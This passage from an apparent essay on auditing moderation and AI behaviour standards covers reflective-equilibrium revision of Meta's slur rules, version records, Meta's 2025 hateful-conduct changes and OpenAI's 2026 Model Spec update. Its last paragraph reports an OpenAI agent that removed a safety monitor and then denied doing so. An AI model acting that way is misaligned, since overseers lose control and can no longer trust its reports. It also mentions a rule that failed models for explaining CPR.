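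The remedy is to set the standards, thresholds and order of presentation before anyone sees the results, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for metrics. If the auditor later notices an important standard that everyone overlooked, they can add it and label it as a late addition. The contract can also require the platform to quote the results together, and a technical standard could make this kind of disclosure routine.

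Even when the standards are fixed early, a platform can propose lenient ones, so people outside the company should also be able to nominate standards. Where a law applies, the auditor's formal opinion still has to rest on the law, with the other results in a separate part of the report.

### Revising a rule by reflective equilibrium

Disputed cases can also show that a rule needs changing. Philosophers often revise principles using reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in 1971. You start with judgements about particular cases and look for rules that account for them. Where a rule and a judgement conflict, you change whichever you have less reason to keep, and repeat until they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people who keep an appealing principle at the cost of a judgement "bite the bullet". In "wide" reflective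 equilibrium, the rules and judgements must also fit with background theories.

Suppose a panel begins with the rule "remove every post that contains a slur" and considers four posts. The last three resemble real ones that Meta removed and later restored.

| Post | Result under the rule | Panel's first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger calls a gay man a slur | Remove | Remove |
| A drag performer uses a slur for gay people about themselves | Remove | Leave up |
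| A user in Ecuador addresses another user with a class and ethnic slur that many people have reclaimed | Remove | Leave up |
| An Indian video about a 19th-century revolutionary repeats a caste slur that was part of his name | Remove | Remove |

The panel is confident in its judgement about the drag performer, so it looks at what the rule is for. Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, defines slurs as words that create "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation". Because the performer isn't intimidating anyone, the panel keeps its judgement and adds an exception for people who use a slur about themselves.

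The exception doesn't cover the Ecuadorian comment, because its author was addressing someone else. The panel learns that many people now use the word with pride, and widens the exception to include slurs used, in Meta's phrase, "in an empowering way".

The Indian video then fits the exception, but the panel had wanted to remove it. Some members knew the word only as an insult. They learn that Dalits, whom the word targets, have reclaimed it, and that the caption presents its use as a tribute to historical resistance. This time the panel changes its judgement and keeps the rule.

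A fifth post could start another round. Suppose someone outside the group greets a gay colleague with the slur, meaning it kindly, and the colleague hates it. The panel would have to decide whether "empowering" depends on what the speaker intends or on how the target takes it.

The panel's revised rule is close to the one Meta already had. Yet Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) reports that the company removed the Ecuadorian comment, the Indian video and three other posts with reclaimed or positively used slurs, and restored them only after the Oversight Board asked about them. Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) acknowledges that the company had earlier made the same mistake with a drag performer's video, and the Oversight Board has criticised its repeated errors in applying this exception. Rewriting the rule would not have prevented these removals, so an auditor should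 check whether the system follows the existing rule before revising it.

### Shared prejudice and lack of convergence

Reflective equilibrium starts from what people already think, so it may only make their prejudices more consistent. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, mentions the complaint that the method is "reprehensibly conservative", and finds it plausible that philosophers moved to wide reflective equilibrium partly to forestall that complaint.

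The wide version does help. A panel might want to remove photos of gay couples kissing but leave up similar photos of straight couples. It could adopt the rule "affection between people of the same sex is indecent", and its rules and judgements would fit together perfectly. In the wide version, the panel also has to explain why indecency matters. If it says that children shouldn't see sexual content, that reason doesn't distinguish the two sets of photos, so the panel has to find another reason or change its mind.

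A determined panel can always find another reason, so it is important to include the people the rule burdens. A panel with no gay members, for example, might never have thought of the drag performer. Making their judgements part of the starting point makes entrenched prejudice less likely but doesn't rule it out.

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, goes further and argues that Rawls's method is highly implausible and can't achieve what philosophers want from a moral methodology. He may be right about moral theory, but an auditor can use the method more modestly, to list the cases where a rule conflicts with people's judgements and to give a reason for every change, which critics can then challenge.

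Another objection is that different people may reach different equilibria. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members use the method. Although the model constrained how members deliberated and guaranteed that each would reach an equilibrium, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

Stakeholders don't all have to agree on one standard for an audit to be possible. If two coherent standards remain, the auditor can report results under both. But according to the model, there may be far more than two, and a report under 15 standards wouldn't be useful. Someone would then have to choose among them, and reflective equilibrium doesn't determine who that should be.

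### What a revision procedure needs

Companies have had to work out their own procedures for changing rules. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists even on writing model specs.

A procedure for revising the standard first needs triggers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the usual triggers for revising the Model Spec: public feedback, problems that staff find during testing (including rules that reasonable people interpret differently), changes in wider safety policy, and new products or abilities. A platform could add others, such as a run of successful appeals or a large share of decisions for which its rules support either answer.

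A failed audit is a riskier reason to revise the standard, because a company that changed the rule after every failure would end up with a standard that merely described its system. When training teaches a model to break the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right. For example, the rule that led judges to fail models for explaining CPR was probably at fault.

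Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that developers might respond to public criticism by editing only the document, and that pressure to show compliance might lead them to write vague rules or leave out difficult ones. A good test of a revision is whether the reason for it would still hold if the system had passed. The reason for revising the CPR rule would still hold, since people need to know how to save a life whatever the model does.

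Someone also needs the authority to decide on revisions. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and a group from different departments approves the final text. Chan suggests that a developer could also make a named employee responsible for whether its models follow the rules. That would give outsiders somebody to question, but both arrangements leave the decision with the company. Correcting a single case doesn't by itself change the rules. The Oversight Board dealt with the five slur posts in a summary decision, which sets no precedent for the Board.

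Version records matter because rules change often. Meta lists 25 dated versions of its hate speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months. An audit against "Meta's hate speech rules" could refer to any of them. The record should also cover supporting documents. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* describes how teams for each market update lists of slurs. Adding a word changes what the filter ought to remove, even though the published definition of a slur stays the same.

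When a case prompts a revision to the rules, it also helps to include that case as a worked example, since short descriptions and examples made r/AskReddit's rules much less ambiguous. The examples have to be hard ones, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases.

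When a standard is revised, the auditor should test the system under both the old and new versions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a better score reflects a better system or an easier standard.

### Meta's rule change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its "hate speech" rules and renamed them "hateful conduct". *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Meta now explicitly allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. It also deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion".

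Suppose an auditor's sample contains 50 posts that call gay people mentally ill. Meta's old filter removes 40 of them, and a retrained filter removes five. On all the other posts, both filters make the same 60 errors.

| | Errors under the old rules | Errors under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 70 | 100 |
| Retrained filter | 105 | 65 |

The retrained filter is much worse by the old rules, much better by the new ones, and no different on the other posts. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would show errors falling from 70 to 65, which looks like a slight improvement. The top row shows the effect of changing only the standard, and each column shows the effect of changing only the system.

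These numbers are made up, but Meta did change its rules and its enforcement at the same time, so an auditor could not tell from a fall in removals after January 2025 which change had caused it. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board reported that the January changes had not affected the outcomes of the cases it was publishing. Auditors should make this kind of check. The Board also objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and had not said publicly what human rights review it had carried out, if any.

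Comparing the texts of two versions doesn't always show what changed. Meta moved its ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment from one list to another, so a count of deletions would wrongly include it. Meta also dropped "I hate" and "I despise" from its examples of forbidden contempt, but the policy's introduction still says that it removes "expressions of contempt or disgust". An auditor who found a post saying "I despise" a religious group would have to ask Meta whether the new rules allow it.

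None of this shows whether the change was good. Meta justifies the exception by pointing to "political and religious discourse" about transgender people and homosexuality. But it still forbids users to call people mentally ill because of their religion, even though people argue about religion at least as much. Meta could reply that the political argument is partly about whether being transgender is a medical condition. That reply has some force, but it doesn't explain why the exception covers insults as well as arguments. Dworkin's complaint about treating like cases differently seems to apply here too.

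### OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The update added guidance on using context and retired most of the detailed style rules, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

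Publishing a new Spec doesn't retrain a model, and OpenAI said its models did not yet fully reflect the new version. A model that behaved identically on 28 and 30 October could still get different scores. For example, a reply that broke a retired style rule would fail under the old version and might pass under the new one.

Much of the update changed how the standard was arranged more than what it required. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the strictest principles unchanged. One possible exception is the rule that a model should control and report the side effects of its actions. OpenAI moved this rule from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can override, to a level where users can override it too. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference. An auditor could test this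 by grading the same agent actions under both versions to see whether any grades change.

The newer models that Guo and Wolfe tested generally complied with the Spec more often than the older ones, but Guo and Wolfe expected some of this increase because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. OpenAI considers this effect small. Grading an older model under an earlier version of the Spec would show whether it is small. Guo and Wolfe also plan to change the prompts as the Spec changes, so a future score could differ because of the model, the Spec or the prompts. Keeping some prompts fixed would help separate these causes.

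OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. A model may therefore break a rule because the rule is newer than its training. Writing the Spec ahead of the models is a reasonable way to set goals, but users can't tell which rules a model should already follow. If OpenAI gave each rule a start date, an auditor could tell missed deadlines from work in progress.

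Some failures don't depend on which version of the Spec an auditor uses. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Both versions require honesty, so an auditor can count the false denial as a failure under either.
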